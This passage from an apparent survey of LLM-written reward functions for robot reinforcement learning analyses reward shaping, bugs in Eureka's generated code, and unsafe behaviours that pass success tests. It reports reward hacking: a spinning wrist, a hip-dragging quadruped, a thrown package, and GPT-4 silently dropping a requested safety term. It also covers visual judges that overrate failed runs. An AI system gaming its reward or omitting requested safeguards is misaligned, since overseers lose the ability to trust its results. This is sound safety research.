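If the run goes on indefinitely and the potentials are bounded, the discounted potential of the final state shrinks to zero. The total shaping reward is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state and is therefore the same for every policy. A single loop can still produce a small reward. If Φ(A) = −10 and γ = 0.99, a three-step loop from A yields 0.99³ × (−10) + 10, or about 0.3. Repeating the loop forever gives the agent no advantage, because it collects 10 altogether, the same as if it walked straight to a state with potential zero and stayed there.

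The bonus of 0.02 per forward step cannot take this form. Without discounting, the potential would have to rise by 0.02 on each of the eight forward steps of a lap and stay level on the turns, yet return to its starting value at the end of the lap.

The spinning arm's speed bonus has the same defect. Each full turn brings the wrist back to the same angle and adds 0.1 × 2π × 20, or about 12.6, to the return at any speed. A potential-based version would set Φ to 0.1 times the total joint speed. The arm would then gain reward for speeding up, lose the same amount for slowing down, and earn nothing for spinning steadily. This would still encourage an untrained arm to start moving.

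Shaping can teach the agent to prefer the wrong outcome if the potential is not zero when an episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an episode can end in either of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ = 0.99, the agent receives a shaped reward of 990 for entering the first state and about 110 for entering the second, so it learns to prefer the first. Setting the potential to zero wherever an episode stops, including when it runs out of time, prevents this. For the arm, this cancels the shaping reward for any speed it still has at the end.

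The theorem protects the original reward, whatever it is, which limits its usefulness for generated rewards. If the arm's original reward is minus the distance to the target, then with a potential-based speed term, clean reaching and reaching with a spinning wrist both score −10. The reward no longer encourages the arm to spin its wrist, but it doesn't discourage spinning either.

The theorem also applies only when the shaping is added to a task reward. The functions that Wang and colleagues studied in MiniGrid do add to the environment's reward, though not in potential-based form. Their bonuses cannot flood, because the agent can collect each one only once, but they can still change which policy is best. Eureka's language model writes the whole reward, so there is no original reward for the shaping to preserve. Bahrpeyma points out that, for generated reward programs in general, the guarantee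 is undefined unless somebody explicitly links the replacement reward to the task.

A safe potential may still not be useful. Klassen notes that the ideal Φ is the best return obtainable from each state, which would make learning easy, but a designer who already knew these returns would have little need to train the agent. In practice, people use rough estimates, such as the distance left to the goal.

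### A spin penalty that fades with speed

Some mistakes have nothing to do with loops or variable names. One is in the spin penalty that Eureka added to its reward for a robot hand turning an object towards a target orientation. Let w be the object's rotation speed. In the code that Ma and colleagues print, the penalty is zero up to w = 0.5, and above that it is

exp(−5(w − 0.5)),

which the function multiplies by 0.2 and subtracts from the reward. The minus sign in the exponent is what makes the penalty fade:

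| Rotation speed w | Penalty before weighting | Amount subtracted per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.951 | 0.190 |
| 0.60 | 0.607 | 0.121 |
| 1.00 | 0.082 | 0.016 |
| 2.00 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |

The other terms add up to at most 0.8 per step, so a deduction of 0.19 is substantial and one of 0.0001 is negligible. An object turning at 0.6 can escape the penalty by slowing below 0.5 or by speeding up. A formula such as 1 − exp(−5(w − 0.5)) would have been zero at w = 0.5 and risen towards its maximum as w increased, which was presumably the intent.

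The mistake would also be hard to see in the component values that Eureka feeds back to the language model. The penalty is zero when the object is almost still and practically zero when it is spinning wildly, so the logged values would look like those of a working penalty.

The same function may score rotation incorrectly. It compares the object's rotation with the target's by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. If the lists are quaternions, a four-number format for rotations that is common in simulators, reversing the sign of all four numbers leaves the orientation unchanged. The sum can then be −1 for a perfectly aligned object, and the code would give that object almost no reward for its rotation, as if it were completely misaligned.

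Ma and colleagues do not report a policy that exploits the fading penalty. The rotation term gives some protection against this. It is large only when the object is close to its target orientation, and a fast-spinning object spends little time there, so spinning the object adds little to the reward. The arm with the spinning wrist has no such protection, because its wrist can turn without moving the fingertip off the target.

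## Rewards that pass the success test but produce unsafe movement

A generated reward can contain no coding mistakes, score highest in its search, and still train a robot to move dangerously, as with the arm that reaches its target while its wrist spins. Debugging the reward code would not help, because the fitness function leaves out something people care about and the search therefore doesn't select for it.

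Robots often complete tasks unsafely even without automatically generated rewards. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) tested robot policies that act on camera images and written instructions. One of them, OpenVLA-oft, succeeded in 48 percent of episodes, and 12.5 percent of those successes were unsafe. Another, ACT, was unsafe in 37.5 percent of its successes. The more capable models tended to have fewer unsafe successes.

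### The argument that selection removes safety terms

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, made a stronger claim about searches like Eureka, which is that they actively favour unsafe rewards. In steps, the argument is:

1. The search ranks candidate rewards by the score their policies earn in simulation.
2. A robot can often raise that score by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally.
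3. A safety term, such as a penalty on motor torque, discourages this and so lowers the score.
4. The search therefore tends to keep rewards without safety terms.

DrEureka puts a safety instruction in the prompt, so that the language model writes the safety terms together with the rest of the reward and can balance them. An engineer could instead add penalties to the winning reward afterwards, but Ma and colleagues objected that someone would have to define them by hand, and that a penalty much larger than the other terms can make the robot too cautious to do its job.

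For a running robot, plain Eureka's prompt specified only a forward speed of exactly 2 metres per second. DrEureka's prompt added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with small changes between consecutive actions. It also specified a torso height of 0.34 m, a level body, and smooth leg movements that stay away from the joint limits, so a person still had to list these requirements.

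The fitness function stayed the same. At each step it gives

exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25),

where v is the forward speed, and it measures nothing else. The instruction changes which rewards the model proposes, but the search still picks the one that best matches the target speed.

### The tests on a real quadruped

The robot, a small four-legged Unitree Go1 with 12 joints, was tested on a 5-metre track. DrEureka also used domain randomisation, which means training a policy in simulations with varied friction, masses and motor strengths so that it can cope when the real world differs from the simulator. The system first tested how far it could change each physical parameter before an already trained policy failed. It gave those limits to GPT-4, which wrote 16 sets of narrower ranges. DrEureka then trained policies on each set.

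| Reward | Randomised physics | Real speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | Human-chosen ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |
| Plain Eureka | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| DrEureka | Human-chosen ranges | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | GPT-4's ranges, given only parameter names | 0.09 | 0.31 |

The gap between 0.00 and 1.66 overstates what the safety instruction did, because plain Eureka also lacked domain randomisation. An appendix to the paper isolates the instruction by leaving randomisation out of both versions:

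| Safety instruction | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| No | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.00 |

Without the instruction, the simulated robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground, and the real robot fell on its face at the starting line. The instruction therefore enabled the real robot to walk without falling over, and randomisation accounted for the rest of the improvement, from 1.21 to 1.66.

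Randomisation also seems to explain most of DrEureka's lead over the human design. When both used the human-chosen randomisation ranges, the policy trained on the generated reward reached 1.35 m/s and the one trained on the human-written reward reached 1.32 m/s, a negligible difference given how much the runs varied.

A safe reward did not by itself ensure safe movement. In two further tests, GPT-4 chose the ranges without the limits that DrEureka had measured. It saw only the names of the parameters in the first test and very wide default limits in the second. Both tests kept DrEureka's reward, with its terms for height, smoothness and joint limits, yet 15 of the 16 policies in each test were jerky and dangerous. Many immediately tripped the controller's motor power protection, a protective stop that acts as a simple runtime monitor, and Ma and colleagues counted those trials as zero. The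 average distance of 0.31 m in the first test implies that the one remaining policy walked almost the whole track.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true of Eureka by design, though some of its successors rank candidates by other measures.

The quadruped result supports the second premise. If each robot had held its average simulated speed, the dragging gait would have earned about 0.89 per step under the fitness function, and the safer gait would have earned about 0.70. But this is one comparison on one task, and the spreads of the two speeds overlap slightly.

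The premise also depends on what the fitness function counts. When DrEureka trained a robot hand to rotate a cube, the fitness function gave no extra credit above 0.25 radians per second, because the simulator measured high rotation speeds badly. Straining the motors to exceed that speed would therefore gain nothing. When DrEureka trained the quadruped to balance on a yoga ball, fitness was the number of steps it stayed on, and jerky movement would probably have made it fall off sooner.

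The yoga ball example also counts against the claim that safety terms lower the score. In one revision, GPT-4 raised the weight on smooth movement from 0.1 to 0.5, and the average task score during training rose from 116 to 408. Similarly, in the original Eureka experiments, GPT-4 added a penalty on the energy of a humanoid's actions, and the humanoid's running score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. GPT-4 changed other parts of the reward in both revisions, so neither case isolates the effect of the safety term. But they show that a search can keep or even strengthen a safety term while the score rises.

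The conclusion fits the dragging quadruped poorly. The reward that won plain Eureka's search was

exp(−(v − 2)² / 2) − 0.25 × (change in action) − 0.25 × (rotation speed of the body).

After the search, the reward still had two safety terms that penalised rough movement, but none of its three terms would stop the robot from dragging its hip.

DrEureka's winning reward includes torso height, and it multiplies its terms together:

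exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5 × height error) × (orientation) × (joint limits) × (smoothness).

When the factors of a reward are multiplied together, a low value for any one of them lowers the whole reward. Speeding up from 1.70 to 1.83 m/s raises the first factor by 14 percent, but letting the torso sink by 2.6 cm cancels that gain (if height in the formula is in metres). A robot that drags its hip to run slightly faster would therefore lose reward overall.

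Safety terms can also be too strong. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) describes rewards in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, surrounded forward speed with conditions and penalties. One humanoid reward gave

3.5 × tanh(speed) × (uprightness) × (heading) + 1.0 × (uprightness) + 0.8 × (heading) + 0.5 × (height),

minus penalties for hopping and vertical movement, and penalties weighted at 8 for a low body and for ending the episode early. If each posture score has a maximum of 1, a humanoid that stands perfectly still earns 2.3 per step. An untrained one that tries to walk gains little at first and risks the large penalties for falling, so it may never discover walking.

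A search that ranks rewards by forward progress would rightly discard one whose penalty prevents walking. But the same ranking also counts only the lost speed when a penalty slows a robot from 1.83 to 1.70 m/s and keeps its hip off the ground. The evidence therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument: selection keeps safety terms that raise the score or leave it unchanged, but does not protect those that reduce speed. A stronger test would compare how often safety terms appear in winning and losing candidates over many searches.

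### Correcting the gait by watching it

A person watching a video can often see what the fitness function doesn't measure. In the Eureka paper, Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic feedback with ordinary comments about how a simulated humanoid moved. In each round, GPT-4 wrote one reward, and a person watched the policy trained with it.

The first reward already penalised energy use, joints at their limits and falling, but the humanoid still moved forward in squat jumps. After the person asked for running, it alternated its legs but kept its torso very low, like a duck walking. With the next version, it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then added penalties for fast rotation and for using the legs unequally, but dropped the earlier penalty for a low torso, which the person noticed and asked it to restore.

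The language model dropped the safety term when it rewrote the whole function. This procedure did not rank candidates, so selection did not cause the omission. A person caught the change by reading the code, but a numerical search would have detected it only if the fitness had fallen.

Ma and colleagues then showed two videos, in random order, to 20 students who had not worked on the project. One humanoid had trained on the reward shaped by comments, and the other on Eureka's original best reward. A large majority preferred the first, although it ran a bit slower and its reward had a lower fitness score. Ma and colleagues also describe its gait as safer and more stable, but the study compared only one pair of policies and measured viewers' preferences, not impact forces or falls.

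*ICPL*, by Yu, Tan and colleagues, extends this approach by asking a language model to improve the rewards using people's feedback on videos of the trained policies, so people still have to watch the videos.

### The Reward Design Agent

Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images and video, to watch the agent's movement. Their system, RDA, starts from a written instruction, such as to go up to a package, get behind it and push it to a target without losing contact. The model, GPT-5, breaks the instruction into subtasks and writes several candidate rewards, each a weighted sum with one component per subtask.

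RDA trains a policy on each candidate and records several episodes. GPT-5 scores every subtask in every episode from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA averages the scores and keeps the candidate with the highest average, so the visual score replaces the fitness function. GPT-5 then revises any vague subtasks and rewrites the reward to address the failures it described. RDA runs this cycle five times.

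In the package task, the humanoid soon learned to deliver the box every time by leaning its torso against it, which would have passed a success test. GPT-5 scored the subtask of placing both hands on the box at 0.5 and noted that the hand contact was weak. It then multiplied the reward for forward motion by the lower of the two hands' contact values, so the humanoid received no reward for moving the box unless both hands were touching it.

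Lee and colleagues tested RDA on 12 tabletop tasks, such as inserting a plug, and four whole-body humanoid tasks. A different model, GPT-4.1, watched five videos of each policy and rated how well the behaviour matched the instruction. The table gives those ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the ordinary success rates:

| Method | Agreement, tabletop | Success, tabletop | Agreement, humanoid | Success, humanoid |
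|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reward | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above RDA |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

Eureka used the same language model and the same amount of compute as RDA. It did almost as well as RDA on the tabletop tasks, where there are fewer ways to complete a task badly. On the humanoid tasks, its success rate was slightly higher than RDA's, but its agreement was much lower. For example, its humanoid threw the package to the goal.

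Visual feedback accounts for most of the improvement. On two representative tasks, Eureka's agreement was 0.31, or 0.35 when each round could start from the previous round's best policy. Adding visual analysis of recorded episodes raised agreement to 0.82, and then also breaking the task into subtasks raised it only slightly, to 0.84.

The ratings should be treated with some caution because RDA's search maximises a score from one OpenAI vision-language model and a related OpenAI model then grades the result, so the two may share blind spots. A movement can also follow its instruction and still be unsafe. The package instruction asks the humanoid to maintain contact, which rules out throwing, but an instruction to "move the fingertip to the target" does not mention the wrist, so an arm could follow it while its wrist spins.

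Other tests suggest that visual judges can miss large differences between policies. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) trained quadrupeds to trot and scored them with both a video model and a simulator measure that combined survival, speed, foot contacts and smoothness. The policy from *Language to Rewards* got 4.61 out of 5 from the video model but only 9.8 percent on the simulator measure, while ROOT's own policy got 4.67 and 86.8 percent.

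Some errors are much simpler. In *RoboReward* (2026), a robot told to pull out a drawer failed to grip the handle and the drawer stayed shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave the attempt 5 out of 5. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) studied robots that repeatedly retrain themselves and must decide whether each new version is an improvement. Decisions based on ready-made visual judges matched those based on the true success check in only 24 to 27 of 38 cases, compared with 35 for decisions based on a classifier used in the training loop.

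Such errors are more harmful in a search, because the more candidates it tries, the more likely it is to find and select one that the judge overrates.

### What a better fitness function would contain

Someone who saw the quadruped dragging its hip could simply add torso height to the fitness function. For a known fault, this is a good answer. The search would then prefer rewards that keep the torso up, even if they cost some speed. To deal with the failures described so far, though, a fitness function would need several additions:

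| Measurement | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Speed of every joint throughout the episode | An arm that reaches the target with its wrist spinning |
| Torso height, and which body parts touch the ground | A quadruped that drags its hip |
| Contact with the package while it moves | A humanoid that throws the package |
| Highest contact force at any step | A brief, hard impact |
| Movement of objects outside the task | A robot that knocks something aside |
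| Performance under varied physics | A gait that works in only one version of the simulator |

The measurements have to cover the whole episode. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which checks successful robot runs against separate safety conditions, includes a run in which the contact force exceeded its limit and returned to normal within one control step. A test of the final state would miss this, and so might a judge that sees only a few video frames. In another run, the robot pushed aside an object unrelated to the task, which was still out of place at the end.

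A fitness function that penalised motor torque, a plausible general measure of strain, could still pass the spinning arm, because a wrist turning at a steady speed needs only enough torque to overcome friction. A function that measured joint speed would detect the spinning.

The designers must also decide how to combine the measurements. In the earlier case, the spinning arm succeeds in 95 percent of trials and the clean one in 80 percent. If fitness is the success rate minus c times the wrist speed, the spinning arm scores 0.95 − 6c and the clean arm 0.80, so the clean arm scores higher only if c is above 0.025. A fixed limit on wrist speed would reject the spinning arm whatever its success rate, but the designers would have to choose the limit, and some tasks require a fast wrist.

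Such a fitness function is still easier to write than a good reward, because it doesn't have to guide an untrained robot towards the task and can use simple pass-or-fail limits. But the training algorithm doesn't use it, so every candidate in a round could exceed a limit. If all 16 do, rejecting them leaves the search with no candidate to improve, unless the feedback to the language model includes which limit each policy broke and by how much.

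The designers of the fitness function also need to know which failures to measure. Torso height is an obvious addition once someone has seen the robot drag its hip, but before that the designers have to foresee the problem, much as someone writing a reward function does. Visual judges can help because they can sometimes detect a fault that nobody listed, which people can then turn into a measurement.

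Performance on real hardware is harder to include. Ma and colleagues could not easily rank DrEureka's 16 final policies in simulation because each had trained under different physics, so they ran all of them on the real robot.

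## Hardcoded penalties

If an arm spins its wrist because the reward function pays for movement, the obvious remedy is to charge for the spinning. A hardcoded penalty does this with a fixed term, chosen by a person. If r is the generated reward at one step and p measures the unwanted behaviour, the agent trains on

r − w × p,

where the weight w stays the same throughout training.

A constraint limits a behaviour instead of penalising it. The designer sets the limit in units such as radians per second, and the training method looks for the highest-scoring policy within it.

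A penalty works only if the designer can name the bad behaviour, measure it, and weight it correctly against the task. A constraint removes the need to choose a weight, but someone still has to name and measure the behaviour.

The penalty weights are hard to set by intuition. Ma and colleagues list nine penalties in the human-written reward for the quadruped in DrEureka, with weights from 0.6 for a torso at the wrong height to five billionths for joint acceleration. The range probably reflects units more than importance, since squared joint accelerations are very large and height errors are fractions of a metre.

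### Charging the arm for speed

Suppose the designers of the two-jointed arm see it spinning both joints and blame the shoulder, which is what keeps the fingertip off the target. They allow the shoulder 2 radians per second and charge 1 per step for each radian per second above that. Alternatively, they charge every joint for all its speed, at some weight w. The returns are:

| Policy | No penalty | Shoulder speed above 2 | All speed, w = 0.05 | All speed, w = 0.5 | All speed, w = 3 |
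|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean reaching | −6 | −6 | −8 | −26 | −126 |
| Spinning both joints | +140 | −660 | +20 | −1,060 | −7,060 |
| Reaching with a spinning wrist | +114 | +114 | +52 | −506 | −3,606 |
| Not moving at all | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 | −100 |

The shoulder penalty subtracts 200 × 4 = 800 from the reward of the policy that spins both joints. It subtracts nothing from the policy that reaches with a spinning wrist, which now has the highest reward of the four and passes the success test. The designers measured the shoulder's speed correctly and made the penalty large, but they should have penalized the wrist's speed.

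Penalising the speed of every joint works if the weight w is right. The speed bonus adds 0.1 per unit of joint speed and the penalty subtracts w, so spinning the wrist loses reward once w exceeds 0.1. But the penalty also applies to clean reaching, where the shoulder speeds add up to 40 over the episode. The return for clean reaching is therefore −10 − 40(w − 0.1), which falls below the −100 for standing still when w passes 2.35. At a slightly lower weight, once w passes about 2.1, an arm that moves at the same steady pace but can stop at any time does best by stopping short of the target.

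The workable range for w, from 0.1 to 2.1, applies only to this reward function. If a language model writes the same reward with every term ten times larger, the four policies keep their original order, but the workable range moves to between 1 and 21. A penalty of 0.5 would stop the wrist from spinning under the first version but not under the second. This is a particular problem for a search like Eureka's, whose reward functions have no fixed scale.

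A penalty proportional to speed does not make the arm move gently. Turning the shoulder through 2 radians incurs the same total penalty at any speed, because moving twice as fast takes half as many steps. Penalizing the square of the speed would give fast movements a larger total penalty.

### Penalties on two generated rewards

Two students on a reinforcement learning course at Stanford University tested penalties on rewards written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. They used two simulated tasks for a robot arm. In PickAndPlace, the arm lifts an object and carries it to a target. In Slide, it pushes an object so that it slides to one. (They also tried a simple reaching task, but every method solved it almost perfectly.)

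GPT-4o first wrote a reward for each task in one attempt. For PickAndPlace, the reward was 1 when the object was within 0.05 of the target and the negative of its distance from the target otherwise. For Slide, the reward was the negative distance minus 0.01 times the size of the action, with no bonus for reaching the target. The students then had GPT-4o refine its rewards in a Eureka-style loop.

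They compared the outcome with three defences. The first was an ensemble: GPT-4o wrote three rewards, and the agent received the lowest of the three at each step, so that a trick would have to fool them all. Another was KL regularisation, a training penalty for moving away from a reference policy, in this case one trained on a bare success signal. The last was a set of physics penalties. For each measured quantity v with a threshold τ, these subtracted

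c × max(0, v − τ)²

from the reward. The quantities included the size of the action, the change in action from one step to the next (which the students called jerk), the object's speed and acceleration, drops, and slams against the table.

Each policy trained for up to 500,000 steps, and the students evaluated it on 100 episodes. They recorded the success rate, the correlation between an episode's total reward and its success, and how often the action or the jerk exceeded a threshold. These are the results for PickAndPlace, with c = 1 for the physics penalties and a weight of 0.01 for KL regularisation:

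| Method | Success (%) | Reward–success correlation | Action violations (%) | Jerk violations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot reward | 37 | 0.88 | 34.1 | 31.8 |
| Eureka-style reward | 52 | 0.96 | 15.5 | 24.4 |
| KL regularisation | 93 | 0.72 | 23.3 | 57.5 |
| Ensemble | 4 | 0.97 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Physics penalties | 3 | 0.99 | 59.2 | 0.1 |

And for Slide:

| Method | Success (%) | Reward–success correlation | Action violations (%) | Jerk violations (%) |
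|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot reward | 14 | 0.28 | 15.6 | 8.8 |
| Eureka-style reward | 64 | 0.87 | 11.9 | 14.3 |
| KL regularisation | 58 | 0.87 | 2.2 | 9.9 |
| Ensemble | 52 | 0.79 | 7.1 | 9.5 |
| Physics penalties | 62 | 0.82 | 2.9 | 4.8 |

On Slide, the physics penalties barely changed success, and they cut action violations to about a quarter of their former rate and jerk violations to a third. On PickAndPlace, the same penalties cut success from 52 to 3 percent. The students think this is because grasping and lifting need contact and repeated corrections, which the penalties discourage, whereas smooth movement works well for sliding an object.

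That may explain the failures, but it doesn't explain why action violations rose from 15.5 to 59.2 percent even though large actions were penalized. The arm may have settled into a large action and held it, which would also account for the near absence of jerk. The squared formula would penalize this only lightly if the action was just over the threshold. When c is 1, exceeding the threshold by 0.1 adds a penalty of only 0.01, but the results count it as a full violation.

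Success on PickAndPlace stayed low whatever the weight, at 27 percent with c = 0.1 and 3 percent with both c = 1 and c = 10. On Slide, success was 47, 62 and 0 percent at the same weights. Of the three weights tested, c = 1 was therefore the best for Slide but gave only 3 percent success on PickAndPlace.

KL regularisation was just as sensitive to its weight. Raising the weight from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the success rate from 93 to 17 percent on PickAndPlace and from 58 to 6 percent on Slide. Even at the best weight, it more than doubled jerk violations on PickAndPlace, and the students saw larger, faster corrections in the videos. Staying near a reference policy makes movement gentle only if the reference policy is gentle. With the ensemble, the agent almost never succeeded on PickAndPlace, perhaps because the lowest of three rewards gives an untrained agent little guidance.

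These results come from two simulated tasks, and the students report no repeated training runs with different random seeds. With 100 test episodes, the difference between 62 and 64 percent is too small to be meaningful. Differences between training runs are probably larger, since on Slide the weakest penalty gave lower success than either no penalty or one ten times stronger, which is hard to explain except by chance. The collapse on PickAndPlace is more convincing, because success was well below 52 percent at all three weights.

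The safety measures are also indirect. The students describe the object in PickAndPlace as fragile, but they did not measure force, torque or collisions. A low violation rate is also weak evidence of safety when a policy hardly ever completes the task. Zero jerk violations at 4 percent success does not show that the policy lifts safely, because a motionless arm would also have zero violations.

The correlation also cannot rule out reward hacking. If an arm spins its wrist at full speed in every episode, it gets the same bonus of 120 whether or not it reaches the target. Adding a constant to every return leaves the correlation unchanged, so the spinning arm could still have a correlation of 1. A low correlation, like that of the one-shot Slide reward, does not necessarily indicate a hack either. That reward is still higher for an object on the target than for one nearby, so the agent may just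 have failed to learn.

The study indicates that a fixed penalty can preserve performance on one task and ruin it on another at the same weight, and that the penalty may be the cause of low success afterwards. It covers only two tasks, so it cannot establish how often this happens.

### Asking the language model to write the penalties

Ma and colleagues objected to adding penalties afterwards because it can cause failures like the one in PickAndPlace. DrEureka's safety instruction deals with the problem of scale, since the model has access to the sizes of the other terms when it writes the safety terms.

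Designers still have a part when a language model writes the reward function. For the robot balancing on a yoga ball, designers prompted GPT-4 to penalise unsafe and jittery actions, keep the scaling of those penalties small, and set any weight on motor torque near 0.00001. GPT-4's final reward penalised large and abrupt actions but did not use torque.

For the robot hand that rotates a cube, the human-written reward penalised squared motor torque and the work the motors did. Ma and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a smooth and steady policy, but the reward it wrote had no term for torque, work or abrupt actions. That reward penalised movement of the cube through space, dropping the cube, and fingers straying from their starting position. GPT-4's code also sets a weight of −2.5 for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it.

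On the real hand, policies trained with DrEureka turned the cube an average of 4.67 radians, compared with 3.24 for those trained with the human design. But the DrEureka policies held the cube for an average of only 16.3 seconds of a 20-second trial, while those trained with the human design never dropped it. The two designs also used different randomised physics, so the missing penalties may not be the reason for the drops.

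No study has yet directly compared adding carefully tuned penalties to a generated reward with asking the language model to write safety terms into it. Such a study would apply each method to a copy of the same reward and compare how the resulting robots move. On present evidence, asking the model is a good way to get terms on a sensible scale, and a person should then check that the requested terms are in the code.

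### Limits instead of prices

The formal version of a constraint is a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards, and the constrained kind adds a cost at each step. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost, the problem is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b,

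where b is the limit. A common way to solve it is to train on a penalty whose weight changes. The agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b),

and the algorithm regularly updates the weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C(π) − b)),

where α is a small step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

For the arm, suppose the constraint limits the total speed of both joints, summed over the episode, to 60. Clean reaching has a total of 40. Suppose also that α is 0.00001, λ starts at zero, and the agent always finds the best of the four policies between updates. It begins by spinning both joints, for a total of 2,400, so the first update raises λ to 0.0234. Reaching with a spinning wrist is now best, with a total of 1,240. Seven more updates raise λ to 0.106, which exceeds the 0.1 needed to make clean reaching best,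 without anyone having to work out that threshold.

But clean reaching is under the limit, so λ now falls by 0.0002 per update. After about 30 updates it drops below 0.1, the spinning wrist comes back, and the cycle repeats. Real training changes the policy gradually, which softens these swings, but they are a known weakness of the method. *PPO-EAL* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tries to damp the swings by making the multiplier also respond to how quickly the cost is changing, and by adding a further penalty for being over the limit. According to *CSPO* (2026), methods with this kind of penalty can still oscillate and often need tuning for each task.

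A limit also leaves the faulty incentive in place below it. The arm has 20 units of cost left before it reaches the limit, and the original reward still gives 0.1 for each. Under the best policy allowed, the arm therefore reaches the target and also turns its wrist one radian unnecessarily.

#### Results on robots

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) directly compared penalties with limits in *ECO*, training a 70 cm humanoid to walk without wasting energy. They first tried nine fixed weights on an energy penalty, from 0.001 to 0.1. Low weights saved little energy, high ones made the robot fall, and none gave a satisfactory balance. They then removed energy from the reward and limited energy use to 60 joules per 24-second episode, an average of 2.5 watts. On the real robot, the policy trained with the limit used 1.75 watts on average and the one trained with the penalty used 3.91, at almost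 the same speed.

Huang and colleagues still had to search for the limit, trying 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules and choosing the one that best combined low energy use with stable walking. This is easier than searching over weights, because a joule means the same thing whatever else is in the reward. They based the limit on the motors' mechanical power because they could not measure the robot's total energy use. When they imposed five constraints at once, the robot stayed up for less time, and none of the algorithms met the limit on self-collision.

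Ding and colleagues tested limits on a simulated seven-jointed arm reaching for targets, a setup close to the spinning arm. Its joints and hand had to stay below 90 percent of their permitted speeds in all but 0.1 percent of samples. With ordinary training, the arm exceeded the joint limit 0.51 percent of the time and the hand limit 2.9 percent of the time. The damped version of their method brought both rates below 0.09 percent. It also earned nearly twice the reward. A limit cannot raise the best possible return, so this suggests that ordinary training had got stuck below it.

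They also trained policies in simulation to fit a gear onto a shaft, with a limit on contact force, and ran them on a real arm without further training. Over 20 trials, the constrained policy succeeded 80 percent of the time and the ordinary one 30 percent. In successful trials, the mean peak force fell from 53.4 newtons to 28.7, and to 21.5 with damping. Even with damping, the mean peak force was above the 15-newton threshold used in training. The constraint only required the simulated arm to stay below that threshold most of the time.

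Ding and colleagues acknowledge that such constraints are soft. In their training runs on a simulated quadruped, the damped method clearly met every limit with two of five random seeds. *Learning When to Act* (2026) reports worse results for an adjusted multiplier on a simulated quadrotor, with hard violations reaching 35 percent.

#### Constraints that cut off future reward

Some methods don't use a multiplier. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with an arm on its back. Whenever the robot breaks a limit, the method multiplies its current and future rewards by 1 − δ. For soft limits, such as a body speed of 0.25 metres per second, δ grows with the size of the violation, up to 0.25. For hard limits, such as not falling over, δ is 1, so the robot earns nothing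 more.

This can backfire if the reward contains penalties. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 1.5 for excessive power, for a total of −0.5. Breaking a soft limit on that step raises the total to −0.375, and breaking a hard limit raises it to zero. The arm's reward would favour breaking a hard limit on the first step, which returns zero, over reaching cleanly, which returns −6.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by making every term positive. They replace the penalty on power with a bonus that is largest when power is zero and shrinks as power rises. Losing future reward then always lowers the total reward. In simulation, the method cut time spent over soft limits by up to a factor of ten compared with unconstrained training, with no violations of hard limits.

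The method also responds only to the worst violation at any moment, so a robot already well over one limit can slightly exceed another without any extra penalty. The designers still had to decide what to limit, and they constrained the legs and body but not the arm's joints, because the arm moves in free space and a lower-level controller enforces its limits. The reward includes some incentive to limit the arm's power use, but a wrist that spun needlessly within the controller's limits would break none of the training constraints.

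## Randomness in the policy

A penalty or a limit covers only behaviour that somebody has thought to measure. Randomness could in principle also protect against hacks that nobody foresaw, because an agent that doesn't always take its highest-scoring option may pass over them. "Randomness" here refers to four very different methods: noise added to actions, an entropy bonus, quantilisation and KL regularisation. The first two spread the agent's choices without regard to which options are safe, while the last two tie them to behaviour that people already trust.

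### Noise added to actions

Under the most common rule, ε-greedy, the agent takes

the highest-scoring action with probability 1 − ε, and a random action with probability ε.

An agent that sometimes tries random actions during training is less likely to settle on the first behaviour that earns any reward. But this randomness does not correct a reward function that favours the wrong behaviour.

Suppose the arm from the earlier example sets its wrist speed directly at each step, and one choice in ten is random, drawn uniformly from full speed in one direction to full speed in the other. The random choices average 3 radians per second. An arm that otherwise spins its wrist at 6 radians per second averages 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 3 = 5.7, which lowers its wrist speed bonus from 120 to 114. An arm that otherwise keeps its wrist still averages 0.3 and collects a bonus of 6, so spinning still earns 108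 more. If a fraction ε of the choices is random, the difference is 120 × (1 − ε), so no amount of randomness makes keeping the wrist still earn the larger bonus.

Random actions can also lead an agent straight to a state where its reward is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a correct reward just under 1. Every other action leads to a corrupt state, where the observed reward is 1 but the true reward is 0. With 100 actions, a random choice leads to the corrupt state 99 percent of the time.

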